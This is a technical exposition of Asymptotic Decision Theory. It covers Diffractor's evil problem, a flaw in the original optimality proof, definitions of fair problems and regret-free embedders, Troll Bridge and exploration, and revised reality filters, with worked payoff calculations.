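The targeted agent in this story knows that it can't win the $1,000. The argmax agent doesn't reason that way. Suppose an embedder contains a copy of its own argmax agent, which Omega runs to decide which box to fill. The strategies are "always plain" and "always shiny". Let p be the market's probability that the argmax agent takes the shiny box. The expected payoffs are:

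- plain box: 1000p, because it holds the money when the argmax agent takes the shiny box;
- shiny box: 10 + 1000(1 − p).

(Dividing these amounts by 1,010 would put them between 0 and 1, as the definition of an embedder requires.)

The argmax agent takes the plain box when p is high and the shiny box when p is low. As in the earlier examples, the price settles where the agent is indifferent:

1000p = 10 + 1000(1 − p), so p = 0.505

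At this price, the market's expected payoff is $505 for either strategy. But the money is always in the box the argmax agent doesn't take. The agent takes the shiny box on 50.5% of turns, getting $10 each time, and gets nothing on the other turns, so it averages $5.05 per turn. "Always plain" would have earned a hundred times as much. Diffractor's post gives 50.25%, $502.50 and $5.025, which differ slightly from the solution of this equation but lead to the same conclusion.

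"Always plain" wins here without any computation, and it is on the argmax agent's own list of strategies. In some other problems of this kind, other agents may win only because they have enough computing power to work out what the target will do.

Two more calculations, which are not Diffractor's, show where the loss comes from. In the first, the agent has a fair coin that Omega can't predict. If it tosses the coin to choose a box, it finds the $1,000 half the time and gets the shiny box half the time, for an average of $505. The argmax agent also expects $505. The market can't predict the agent's choice any better than it could predict a coin toss, but Omega can, because it runs the same program on the same prices. Adding the coin to the list of strategies doesn't help, because the embedder values a coin toss at the average of the two boxes. That is never more than the value of the better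 box, so the argmax agent has no reason to prefer the coin.

Second, suppose Omega knows only the market's probability p, and puts $1,000 × p in the plain box and the rest in the shiny one. The expected payoffs are the same as before and p again settles at 0.505, but now the agent actually gets $505 from whichever box it takes. The predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor had the same limitation. Omega can exploit the agent in the evil problem because Omega knows more about the agent's choice than the market does.

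### Why the other box always looks better

Experience doesn't correct the agent's mistake. After each turn, the agent can calculate what each box would have given it, and the box it didn't take always held $1,000. Diffractor points out that this problem affects every decision theory that treats the environment as a function and plugs actions into it. The function's outputs are correct, since the plain box does contain the money on 50.5% of turns, but those are the turns when the agent takes the shiny box.

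Diffractor had described the same fault in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post about when an agent would choose successors that make decisions the way it does. The post's first condition is that the expected payoff of "I take an action" must equal that of the particular action the agent takes. This condition fails in the post's example, a game of matching pennies against a powerful predictor. An agent that puts actions into a function learns to randomise between heads and tails, because the option it didn't take keeps turning out better. It ends up expecting 0.5 from each, but 0 from "I take an action".

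An agent that uses conditional expectations meets the condition, since it expects 0 in all three cases. In the evil problem, it would expect nothing given that it takes the plain box and $10 given that it takes the shiny one. It would always take the shiny box and get $10 a turn, about twice as much as the argmax agent. Conditional expectations stop the agent from expecting rewards it won't get, but they don't make it competitive. If Omega targeted this agent, the plain box would hold $1,000 on every turn, and any other agent could take it.

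ADT's reality filter doesn't detect the problem either. Suppose Omega targets the ADT agent, and the only embedder on the agent's list describes exactly that. The ADT agent is then the argmax agent for this embedder. The embedder passes the filter because its payoff with the ADT agent in the slot averages $5.05, the same as the real payoff.

### The error in the original proof

The original ADT paper had a theorem that appeared to rule out such results. It claimed that the part of the algorithm that chooses a strategy for a given embedder *dominates* every strategy on the list. In the 2018 write-up, agent a dominates agent b on an embedder E if

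limsup_{t→∞} (1/t) × Σ_{i=1}^{t} (E_i(b) − E_i(a)) ≤ 0

The sum is the total amount by which b has outperformed a up to turn t, and dividing it by t gives the average per turn. The condition requires this average to eventually stay below any fixed level above zero. Agent a can still fall further behind forever, as long as its average loss per turn shrinks to 0. For example, if it loses 1/√i on turn i, its total loss after t turns is about 2√t, so its average loss is about 2/√t, which shrinks to 0. The argmax agent fails the condition in the evil problem because "always plain" stays ahead of it by an average of $499.95 per turn.

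The first step of the proof was to group strategies by their expected payoff in the limit. The soft argmax, which mixes strategies that score about equally well, eventually uses only strategies from the best group. The next step was to infer that the agent's behaviour comes to match that of any one strategy in the group. The continuity condition would then have made its payoff the same too.

Diffractor noticed that this conclusion doesn't follow, because two strategies can have equal payoffs and behave quite differently. If "always left" and "always right" are equally good, the soft argmax mixes them half and half. The mixture doesn't become similar to either, however long the agent runs.

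This error matters even in a simple game with no hostile predictor. The agent and an opponent each choose left or right, and the agent earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent but makes its own random draw. "Always left" and "always right" each earn 1 because the opponent always makes the same move. The soft argmax goes left half the time and so does its opponent, so they match only half the time and the agent earns 0.5 on average.

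If the agent goes left with probability q, its expected payoff is q² + (1 − q)². This varies continuously with q, and both fixed strategies have constant payoffs. The game therefore meets the restrictive conditions under which the original paper claimed good performance, but the agent still earns half as much as either strategy on its list.

Diffractor had also offered the evil problem as a counterexample to the theorem. A commenter objected that the problem can't be built against the original version of ADT, because Omega may be unable to compute the limiting behaviour that the theorem describes. Diffractor agreed and added that agents in the original paper can output probabilities. The commenter replied that the limit blocks the construction even if agents can't randomise.

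The commenter at first thought the proof might be valid, but accepted that it contained an error once Diffractor identified the step. They added that a similar proof might still succeed. The two counterexamples apply to different versions of the theory. The matching game defeats the original agent but not the 2018 argmax agent, which copies one of the two fixed strategies and earns 1. The evil problem defeats the 2018 agent, which Omega can run.

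### What makes a problem fair?

No agent can do best on every problem, since someone could always write a problem that punishes that agent specifically. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* observed that such examples are little help in judging which theory is good, because anyone can invent one to favour or harm any theory. The hope was to define a class of fair problems and find a theory that does at least as well as every rival on all of them.

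The original ADT paper used the same definition of fairness as drnickbone: a problem is fair if all agents that take the same action get the same result, however they reached their decision. The evil problem is fair by this definition. Since one can build such a problem against any decision theory, no theory can do best on every problem that is fair in this sense.

Some of drnickbone's readers thought the definition was at fault. They argued that the first problem is still discrimination, but less obvious. A program that differs from TDT only by a comment in its source code could tell that Omega hadn't simulated it, so it could safely take both boxes. Every agent except TDT has this extra information.

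Another commenter described a variant in which neither theory is singled out. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or an agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT), which values an action by what it causes. The TDT agent takes only the opaque box and the CDT agent takes both, so the opaque box is full half the time. The TDT agent averages $500,000 and the CDT agent averages $501,000. (The comment gives $500,500 for the second figure.)

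But the CDT agent's choice is still a mistake, as a reply to that comment points out. If CDT took only the opaque box, its simulation would do the same, so the box would always be full and the CDT agent would get $1,000,000. The CDT agent earns more than the TDT agent only because it benefits half the time from TDT's choice to take one box, while CDT's choice to take both hurts the TDT agent. An agent can therefore do as well as possible in its own position and still earn less than a rival.

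The definition of fairness also came up in the discussion of *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. One commenter thought that writing the payoff as a function of actions made a separate fairness assumption unnecessary. Diffractor replied that the function could have a predictor of the argmax agent built into it. The payoff would then depend only on the action, but an action's expected payoff would drop sharply once we learn that the argmax agent takes it. In the evil problem, the plain box is worth $505 on average and nothing on the turns when the argmax agent takes it.

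The commenter accepted this and restated the assumption in statistical terms, as a requirement that an action's payoff be uncorrelated with certain facts about what particular strategies do. Without such a condition, an agent can have a reason to rewrite itself. drnickbone had raised the same worry about TDT, whose appeal was that an agent using it would never need to switch to another theory.

### Regret-free embedders

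While trying to prove a new optimality theorem, Diffractor came up with another condition. An embedder E is *regret-free* if, for every embedder F,

liminf_{t→∞} (𝔼_t(E_t(am_E)) − 𝔼_t(E_t(am_F))) ≥ 0

Both terms are expected payoffs in E. The first is for the agent that optimises for E, and the second is for an agent that optimises for some other embedder F. In a regret-free embedder, the second exceeds the first by any given positive amount only finitely many times, so mistaking E for F would give the agent no lasting advantage.

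F can be any embedder, including one that gives 1 for doing what a particular strategy does and 0 for anything else. The argmax agent for that embedder copies the strategy. So on a regret-free embedder, the argmax agent expects to do at least as well as every strategy on its list. This is close to what the original theorem was meant to establish, but here it is part of the definition. Diffractor conjectured that ADT, which has to find the right embedder first, does as well as an agent that was given it, but this remains unproved.

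The evil problem fails the test. Let F be an embedder that rewards taking the plain box. F's argmax agent always takes the plain box and gets an average of $505 in E, while E's own argmax agent gets $5.05.

Diffractor then modified the problem so that Omega predicts whoever is choosing. In the corresponding embedder, the action in the slot also replaces Omega's prediction. The shiny box is then worth $10 to anyone who takes it, and the plain box is always empty. The argmax agent takes the shiny box and no other agent can do better, so this embedder is regret-free. Diffractor thinks decision theories should be judged on this version, because every theory faces the same penalty.

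The following table applies the condition to this problem and two earlier ones. The last column gives the payoff of one other agent in the same embedder.

| Embedder | Its own argmax agent | Another agent | Regret-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-and-10 problem, correct payoffs | 0.8 | 0.4 ("always take the five") | Yes |
| Agent Simulates Predictor, prediction follows the strategy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 ("always take both boxes") | Yes |
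| Evil problem, Omega predicts the argmax agent | $5.05 | $505 ("always plain") | No |
| Modified evil problem, Omega predicts whoever chooses | $10 | $0 ("always plain") | Yes |

A regret-free embedder can still be a bad one to act on. The fixed-prediction embedder for Agent Simulates Predictor is also regret-free, because taking both boxes is always better in it, but an agent that has only this embedder doesn't get the million.

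The modified problem also shows that unfairness excuses only part of ADT's loss. Suppose Omega targets the ADT agent and the agent's list contains only the modified embedder. The agent always takes the shiny box and gets $10, as the embedder correctly predicts. It can't get the $1,000 that other agents would get, which can fairly be blamed on Omega. But if the list contains only the embedder that keeps Omega's prediction fixed on the ADT agent, the agent gets $5.05, although it could have had $10 by being predictable.

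Even with both embedders on the list, the agent can't settle for the $10. If it predictably took the shiny box, the embedder with the fixed prediction would give $1,000 for the plain one. That embedder passes the reality filter, so the agent, choosing optimistically, would select it, take the plain box and find it empty.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Tiling* noted that an ordinary Bayesian reinforcement learner avoids this trap if its starting beliefs don't make it fear that trying things out will lead to disaster. It would come to believe that its action causes the predictor's response, much as such learners come to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem. In effect, it would act on the modified embedder.

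Diffractor thought the regret-free condition was inadequate as a general definition of fairness because it protects only the argmax agent. Suppose Omega targets a theory that always takes the shiny box by always putting the money in the plain box. The argmax agent learns to take the plain box and gets $1,000. It has no regrets, so the embedder counts as fair, even though Omega designed the embedder to harm the other theory.

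If we instead defined fairness separately for each agent, so that a problem is fair to an agent if that agent has no regrets, almost any problem could count as unfair to simple agents. For example, the 5-and-10 problem would be unfair to an agent that always takes the five, because it does worse than an agent that takes the ten, even though it does worse only because of its own bad choice.

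## What happens in problems that punish exploration?

The evil problem penalises an agent for the box it takes, whereas the troll in Troll Bridge penalises an agent for its reasons for acting. LIDT fails Troll Bridge because the troll treats exploration as a bad reason. ADT has no exploration steps, but it sometimes tries inferior actions, and a troll could punish those too.

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that can cross a bridge or take a worse route through the stream. A troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic.

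### A proof that the bridge will explode

In the original version, the agent reasons by proof from the axioms of arithmetic. It gets 10 for crossing the bridge if the axioms are consistent, −10 for crossing if they are not, and 0 for staying off. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get x" and takes the action with the highest x it can prove. According to Demski, this design avoids the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem.

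Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that B has a proof and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's code lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
3. The axioms then prove two different payoffs for something the agent really does, so they are inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge when the axioms are inconsistent, so the agent gets −10.

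So if B is provable, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is therefore provable. The agent finds the proof and does not cross the bridge.

Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, since a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and an agent that insists on proof therefore can't show that the bridge is safe. But the agent's reasoning looks wrong, because it is certain of an explosion when it should be unsure, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

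One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, which would mean proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski replied that a chess player has to work out what a strange move leads to before judging it insane. If the player assumes that only a mad person would make the move, and that a mad person would play the rest of the game badly, the move looks bad only because the player has already rejected it.

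Another commenter pointed out that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. Demski answered that the troll's rule can change along with the agent's code, so the troll always targets whatever counts as a dumb reason for that agent.

A second version gives the agent probabilities, so that it can accept a small risk. To keep its conditional probabilities defined, the agent follows the *chicken rule*, which makes it take any action to which it assigns probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent has proved that crossing is bad, only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the bridge would explode. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, the agent refuses to cross, however small the loss from an explosion. It would stay away even if it lost only 0.000001 in an explosion and still gained 10 from a safe crossing, which Demski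 considers a plain mistake.

He compares the problem to Smoking Lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT refuses to smoke because smoking is a sign of the lesion. In both cases the agent evaluates an action by adding that action to what it knows and inferring what else must be true.

The chicken rule is hard to give up, because without it the spurious proofs return. Demski calls this a catch-22.

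### Why LIDT stops crossing

LIDT's exploration step is a chicken rule with the threshold raised from zero to ε, so in the LIDT version of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an exploration step. *Musings on Exploration* sets the payoffs at 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion, which are used in the rest of this section.

Crossing by choice is always safe. With ε at 1%, an agent that normally crossed would average 0.995, losing a little on the days when it stayed put to explore. But if the market initially predicts that crossing will go badly, the agent crosses only to explore. Every such crossing ends in an explosion, which confirms the prediction. The agent stays put on the other days and averages 0.495.

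A good start may not help either, since an agent could cross safely for a long time and then never cross by choice again. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* sketches a proof that LIDT-style reasoning eventually leads any such agent to stop crossing, though Demski hadn't checked it in detail. Suppose the agent has found a proof that crossing on a given day will cause an explosion. The market's expectation for crossing is then close to 0, below the 0.5 for staying, so the agent will cross that day only as an exploration step, and the bridge will explode if it does. Once again a proof of the claim would make the claim true, which is all Löb's theorem requires.

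Diffractor found the argument sketchy and examined it in a 2018 post, *Passing Troll Bridge*. The argument works only if market prices reflect a proof as soon as one appears. This seems to hold in a standard logical inductor, because a trader can buy unlimited shares in a proved sentence without risk. One small trader could therefore outbid all the traders who still expected crossing to go well.

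The same loophole affects the 5-and-10 problem. Diffractor argued that it invalidates Garrabrant's proof that a rich trader can keep LIDT taking the $5 forever. If a proof appeared that taking the ten pays $10, a small trader could use it to overwhelm the rich one. Diffractor suspected that, with a suitable ordering of proofs, any logical inductor could end up taking either bill.

Diffractor then designed a market that limits each trade according to the trader's remaining wealth. A rich trader bets on a safe crossing whenever the expectation for crossing would otherwise fall to about 0.5, so the agent keeps crossing and the trader wins its bets. A proof of disaster would no longer be sure to change the agent's beliefs, so it would no longer make itself true. The result relies on some assumptions about how evidence arrives and on an unproved claim that the rich trader's opponents can't catch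 up with its wealth. Some fast traders can exploit the new market, so it isn't strictly a logical inductor, but Diffractor says every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for it.

Demski's 2021 post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, calls such solutions worryingly unprincipled. They work because the market responds loosely to proofs. Tightening that response would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions much worse.

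### Is the troll unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that Troll Bridge is weak evidence against exploration, because one can build a similar trap for almost any way of exploring. For example, if an agent explores by overestimating the value of untried actions, the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because of that overestimate. Diffractor compares this to punishing people for running randomised controlled trials, and thinks no agent should have to do well in a problem that penalises its way of learning cause and effect.

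Diffractor at first exempted Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that this is still randomisation. Diffractor agreed that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the agent's highest-ranked action.

Demski separates the serious cases from the unfair ones with two tests. The first is whether the agent fails regardless of its initial beliefs. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, can get past a troll that punishes only exploration if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, because it then crosses, gets 1 and continues. The second test is whether the agent could succeed by acting differently. If the troll also punished anyone who crossed without a record of successful crossings, no agent could build such a record, so failing to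 cross wouldn't be a fault in the agent's reasoning.

### ADT at the bridge

There seems to be no published analysis of ADT on Troll Bridge. The closest remark, in a comment under *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, is that LIDT can do quite poorly when the environment is entangled with the agent's own randomisation. The following analysis is this report's own and assumes that the agent's strategies are "always cross" and "always stay". The outcome depends on what the troll reacts to and what the embedders take as input.

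If the troll reacts only to explicit exploration steps, it never blows up the bridge when the agent uses ADT. The correct embedder E gives 1 for crossing and 0.5 for staying. As in the 5-and-10 problem, E passes the reality filter even when the market expects the agent to take the worse option, and the optimistic choice then leads the agent to cross.

The argument from Löb's theorem fails here. Suppose a proof appeared that crossing would cause an explosion. Under the rules of the problem, this agent's crossings are safe, so the market would predict that the agent would stay. E would still pass the filter and give 1 for crossing. The agent would therefore cross safely, and the existence of the proof wouldn't make its conclusion true. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* concludes that the argument also fails for any theory that doesn't derive the value of an action from what the agent can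 prove about taking it.

The original troll, which reacts to inconsistent axioms, is not much harder to handle. If the market assigns inconsistency a probability of c, crossing is worth 1 − c under an embedder that includes this risk, and the agent crosses when c is below one half. Demski wanted the probabilistic agent to weigh risks this way. Because an embedder has to be computable, it could check only for contradictions with proofs up to some length.

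#### When the troll punishes surprising crossings

Demski's rule is that the troll adapts to the agent, so a troll for ADT should target the agent's rare trials. Suppose it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses on a day when the market gave crossing a probability p below 5%. Embedders still receive only the action as input, not p.

| Embedder | Staying | Crossing, p below 5% | Crossing, p at least 5% |
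|---|---|---|---|
| E (ignores the troll) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| F (applies the troll's rule to p) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

If F is the only embedder, the agent keeps doing whatever the market already predicts. When p is near 0, F assigns crossing a value of 0 and the agent stays. When p is near 1, F assigns crossing a value of 1 and the agent crosses. F is correct in both cases, so the agent never gets evidence against it.

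Adding E makes the agent try the bridge. While p is below 5%, the expected real payoff is 0.5 − 0.5p and E's figure is 0.5 + 0.5p, so the gap is p. With a tolerance of 0.06, E's product is 1 − p/0.06. This exceeds F's 0.5 when p is below 3%, so the agent crosses then and stays when p is above 3%. As a result, p hovers near 3% and the agent crosses on about 3% of days. Because p never gets high enough to satisfy the troll, every crossing ends in an explosion, and the agent averages 0.485. As the tolerance shrinks, the crossings become rarer and the average approaches 0.5, half of what the agent would get by crossing regularly.

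Raising the tolerance above 10% would make the agent cross whenever p was below 5%. Traders would notice and push p past 5%, the bridge would become safe, and the agent would continue to cross. But a troll that used the current tolerance as its threshold would always blow up the bridge during trials, because trials occur at only half that rate.

This looks like the milder kind of failure by Demski's first test, because an ADT agent crosses safely when the market expects it to cross. But this may not last. Suppose F is the only embedder and a proof appears that crossing on some future day will cause an explosion. Under the troll's rule, crossing causes an explosion only if p is below 5% that day. If the market accepted the proof, p would fall, F would recommend staying, and any crossing would be fatal. The proof could therefore make its own conclusion true, as it did for LIDT. Whether the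 full argument works is an open question that depends on how the market responds to proofs.

#### When embedders see the whole strategy

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes a version of ADT in which an embedder receives a whole agent or strategy. This allows an embedder G in which the troll checks the market's probability that *the strategy G receives* will cross. For "always cross", that probability is close to 1, so G gives the strategy a value of 1. It gives "always stay" a value of 0.5.

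With the ADT agent itself in the slot, G gives the real payoff at every value of p, including the explosions when p is low. G therefore passes the filter, and because it offers a payoff of 1, the agent crosses. The first crossings cause explosions, but G still passes because it predicts an explosion when the market doesn't yet expect the agent to cross. E offered the same payoff for crossing but failed the filter as soon as crossings became frequent. With G, the agent keeps crossing long enough for the market to expect it to cross.

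How many explosions this takes depends on how quickly the market learns. If p were the share of past days on which the agent crossed, an agent that had stayed for 100 days would suffer six explosions before its first safe crossing. It would lose 3 in total compared with staying, and six safe crossings would make up the loss. If one explosion destroyed the agent permanently, it would never reach a safe crossing.

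F does no harm when G is also on the list, because both recommend crossing once p is above 5%. A proof of disaster should also do less damage than before, since the agent now crosses whether p is high or low, and the proof gives the market no reason to expect the agent to stay.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the real payoff was proportional to the market's probability, so an embedder that used only actions could replace G. Here the payoff jumps at a probability of 5%, so no fixed table of payoffs for the two actions can match it on both sides of the threshold. The jump also violates the original ADT paper's continuity condition. Demski's stricter filter would also reject G while the agent was staying, as it rejected the correct embedder in the 5-and-10 problem.

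### Making exploration predictable

An agent could satisfy the troll that punishes surprises by making its experiments predictable. *Predictable Exploration* proposes this as a general remedy for the gap between taking an action to explore and choosing it. If the agent crossed on every hundredth day, the market would give those crossings a probability near 1, and the bridge would survive.

But if the agent's market can predict the experiments, the earlier problem with conditional expectations recurs on the other 99 days. Opponents can also exploit predictable experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who knows that the agent is about to cooperate can defect, so the agent learns that cooperating leads to a bad outcome.

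To avoid exploitation, Demski suggests experimenting with policies instead of single actions. One example is NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. Ideally, an opponent that foresaw this policy would cooperate too, and the agent would learn to use the policy. Demski concedes that LIDT would still defect against NicerBot, and that a shrewd opponent might defect until the agent adopted a more generous policy.

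The agent can keep the conditional expectations meaningful by choosing its policy with an early market, as in the two-stage fix for counterfactual mugging. Anyone with a later market can predict the experiments, even though they are unpredictable using the early one, so a troll that consulted the later market would leave the bridge standing.

The two-stage method wouldn't help against a troll that reacts to the exploration clause itself, however predictable the clause is. Demski was fairly sure that policy selection, which uses this method, fails on Troll Bridge. Giving the early market less computing time delays the discovery of the fatal proof, but the market eventually finds it as long as that time keeps growing.

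In other problems, the agent loses because it is predictable. Suppose the agent plays matching pennies and wins 1 if its coin shows a different side from its opponent's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that predictably plays heads always loses to an opponent who foresees this, but one that tosses its coin wins half the time. If the agent experimented predictably with heads and then with tails, it would learn only that both lose.

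A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* described exploration as cutting the links between an agent's choice and everything that predicts it. That helps in matching pennies, but it also cuts the links that make cooperation possible or satisfy the troll. The commenter proposed choosing policies predictably, including policies whose actions are hard to predict, such as tossing a coin. They admitted that the agent would still need a way to learn what each policy leads to when it acts predictably.

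*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* outlines how an agent might learn to randomise in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict its decisions but not its random numbers. The agent treats each mixture of moves, such as playing each move a third of the time, as a separate option. A trader bets that no other option does better than this even mixture in the long run. If the trader is right, the agent should learn to play the even mixture. Otherwise, the opponent must be playing badly enough for the agent to do better. Demski offers this only as a possible proof.

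According to a further calculation that isn't from the literature, an ADT agent whose embedders take whole strategies as input can act predictably at the bridge and randomly in matching pennies, provided "toss a coin" is one of its strategies. At the bridge, "always cross" gets 1 under G and the coin gets 0.75, so the agent always crosses. In matching pennies, "always heads" and "always tails" each get 0 under the corresponding embedder and the coin gets 0.5, so the agent tosses the coin.

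This success in matching pennies depends on which other embedders are on the list. Suppose one of them has the opponent always predict the ADT agent, whatever strategy is in the slot. One of the two sides then always looks at least as good as the coin, as in the evil problem, so the agent can end up picking a side that its opponent has predicted, and it loses whenever it does.

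## Can it be repaired and proved to do well?

Once Diffractor had found the error in the original theorem, there was no proof that ADT performs well. In September 2018 Diffractor proposed a conjecture to replace the theorem, and four weeks later proved a version of the conjecture for a modified agent. The modified agent almost never crashes into its copy in chicken, but it can lose the million dollars that the unmodified agent nearly always won in Agent Simulates Predictor.

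### The conjecture and an attempted proof

Conjecture 1 says that if all embedders on the list are regret-free (none of their argmax agents would gain by optimising for a different embedder), then ADT dominates am_E on every embedder E for which

liminf_{t→∞} R_t(E) > 0

The inequality means that E's accuracy mark eventually stays above some fixed positive number, so the reality filter never rules E out. If the conjecture is true, an agent that has to find the right embedder therefore does at least as well, on average, as one that optimised for it from the start.

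Diffractor's attempted proof looks for a trader who profits whenever the conjecture fails. Let E be the true embedder, and suppose that some other embedder clearly leads in the optimistic choice. The 5-and-10 embedders can illustrate this, though the numbers are not Diffractor's. E gives 0.4 for the five and 0.8 for the ten, and G gives 1 for the five and 0.8 for the ten. The agent is about to act on G and take the five. G is still passing the filter, so the market must expect about the same payoff from both embedders with the agent in the slot, say 0.7. A trader can then make four trades in shares that pay whatever the embedder returns:

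| Trade | Money now | Value later |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a share in G(am_G) | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Buy a share in E(am_G) | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Sell a share in E(ADT) | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Buy a share in G(ADT) | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Total | +0.6 | 0 |

The later values cancel because the agent acts on G, which makes ADT and am_G the same action. The trader keeps 0.6. In general the profit is at least the size of G's lead. G's argmax agent has a higher price in G than E's has in E, and since E is regret-free, G's argmax agent can't be worth more in E than E's own. If such turns kept coming, the trader could make unlimited money, so they must stop. (The deductive process also has to report promptly which embedder the agent used, because a market judges traders by the worst value their holdings could still have.)

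The argument requires the trader to know which embedder the agent will use, which it doesn't when several embedders are nearly tied for the lead. The obvious remedy is to make the trades conditional, with one set for each embedder the agent might use and a refund on the sets that don't apply. But the trader would then have to sell G(am_G) at its conditional price, which may be lower than its ordinary price.

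In Chicken, Delusion, the embedder whose opponent plays as ADT agents really do, values going straight at 0.81. But given that the agent uses Delusion, the opponent also uses it and goes straight, so the conditional price is 0. A trader who planned to sell at 0.81 gets nothing. Diffractor tried more elaborate sets of trades, but they all failed because an embedder can be regret-free and still give its argmax agent a lower payoff when ADT is copying it.

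Diffractor also used the same game to try to disprove the conjecture. The ADT agents average 0.729 in it, while each of the two embedders gives its own argmax agent 0.81 and passes the filter forever. This would refute the conjecture if both embedders were regret-free. In September, Diffractor suspected that Delusion was regret-free but couldn't prove it. In October, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* called the game a counterexample but didn't supply the missing proof.

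### Checking each likely choice separately

The October post changes how the agent tests embedders. One of its two changes had already appeared in the comments on the September write-up. The original reality filter compares two averages, so an embedder can pass if its errors cancel. The improved filter splits the comparison according to which embedder the agent acts on. Writing "F chosen" for the event that the agent acts on F, an embedder E passes if

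Σ_F P_t(F chosen) × |𝔼_t(E_t(ADT_t) | F chosen) − 𝔼_t(U_t | F chosen)| < δ_t

where the sum covers every embedder on the list. For each one, the filter asks how far E's payoff would be from the real one if the agent acted on it, and weights the answer by the market's probability that the agent will.

The old filter accepted the embedder that gives 1 for the five and 0.7 for the ten when the agent took the five on one turn in seven. The embedder was 0.6 too high on those turns and 0.1 too low on the others, so its average error was zero. Under the improved filter, the two errors contribute 0.6 × 1/7 and 0.1 × 6/7, for a total of about 0.17, and the filter rejects the embedder if the tolerance is below that.

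All embedders that pass the improved filter must therefore agree on what the agent gets by acting on any embedder it is reasonably likely to use, though they can still disagree about embedders it almost never uses.

### Why bad conditionals do little harm

Conditional expectations caused LIDT's trouble, because a rich trader can distort them without losing money as long as the condition stays false. The improved filter also uses conditional expectations, but it limits the effect of any distortion by multiplying them by P_t(F chosen). Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so if the market gives F a 0.1% chance of being chosen, even the most distorted conditional expectation adds at most 0.001 to the sum.

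The rich trader's scheme then defeats itself, as the 5-and-10 problem shows. Suppose the list contains E and an embedder F that gives 0.4 for the five and 0 for the ten, and the tolerance is 0.01. To keep the agent from using E, the trader pushes the expected real payoff given "E chosen" down to 0, although the correct value is 0.8.

With the weighting, E's error is 0.8 times the probability that the agent will use it. While that probability is below about 0.6%, E's mark is above one half and its product exceeds F's 0.4, so the agent acts on E and takes the ten. Above 0.6%, the agent returns to F. The agent therefore uses E on about 0.6% of turns, and each time the payoff is 0.8 and the trader loses money. The trader can disqualify E only by making bets that the agent regularly settles. If the tolerance doesn't shrink too fast, these losses eventually ruin the trader and the conditional expectation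 recovers.

### Comparing an action with oneself taking it

The improved reality filter doesn't help in chicken, because Delusion correctly predicts what the agent itself gets, whichever embedder the agent uses. Its only error is in what going straight would be worth if the agent simply put that action into the embedder.

The second change tests for this mistake. The agent can value an embedder's recommendation by putting the recommended action into the slot. It can also put *itself* into the slot and ask what it gets on the condition that it follows the recommendation. Diffractor calls the test the CDT=EDT filter because the two values correspond to causal and evidential decision theory. It can be written as

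P_t(E chosen) × |𝔼_t(E_t(am_E)) − 𝔼_t(E_t(ADT_t) | E chosen)| < δ_t

As before, if the agent is almost certain not to use E, the product is near zero and E passes. The agent has no trustworthy conditional value for such an embedder, so it relies on the value it gets by putting the action into E. When the agent uses an embedder often, it has enough evidence to trust the conditional expectation. The two values then have to agree, so the agent in effect values the embedder by its conditional expectation.

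Diffractor based the comparison on Demski's work on when the two theories diverge. *mixed strategy ratifiability implies cdt edt* considers agents that choose a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. It requires that every action have some minimum probability, so that conditional expectations are well defined, and that agents know which mixed strategy they are choosing, which is called ratifiability. It also assumes that an agent can carry out its mixed strategy without interference, so that nothing else in the world varies with its random choices. Demski, writing as abramdemski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, called this the hardest of the remaining assumptions to accept.

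Two ADT agents playing chicken satisfy the self-knowledge requirement, since the market's odds for Copy and Delusion are accurate, but they violate the interference requirement because both always select the same embedder.

### The filter applied to chicken

The following calculation is not from Diffractor's post. In the stable state of the chicken game, the agents use Delusion on 10% of turns.

| Embedder | How often the agent uses it | Value of its recommended action | What the agent gets when it uses it | Weighted difference |
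|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Delusion | 10% | 0.81 | 0 | 0.081 |

Delusion fails if the tolerance is below 0.081, and Copy passes at any tolerance. The improved reality filter also compares the two values for the actions that *other* embedders recommend. That comparison would add 0.9 × 0.009 to Delusion's total, because Delusion assigns Copy's random strategy a value of 0.801, while the agent gets 0.81 on the turns when it uses Copy. Delusion's total would then be about 0.089, and Copy's would stay at 0.

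The figure of 0.081 is also the amount the agents lose to crashes per turn, since 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081. The two match because the weighted difference is the gap between what an embedder predicts the agent will receive and what the agent receives from using it, multiplied by how often the agent uses it. A shrinking tolerance therefore limits the total shortfall that any one embedder can cause.

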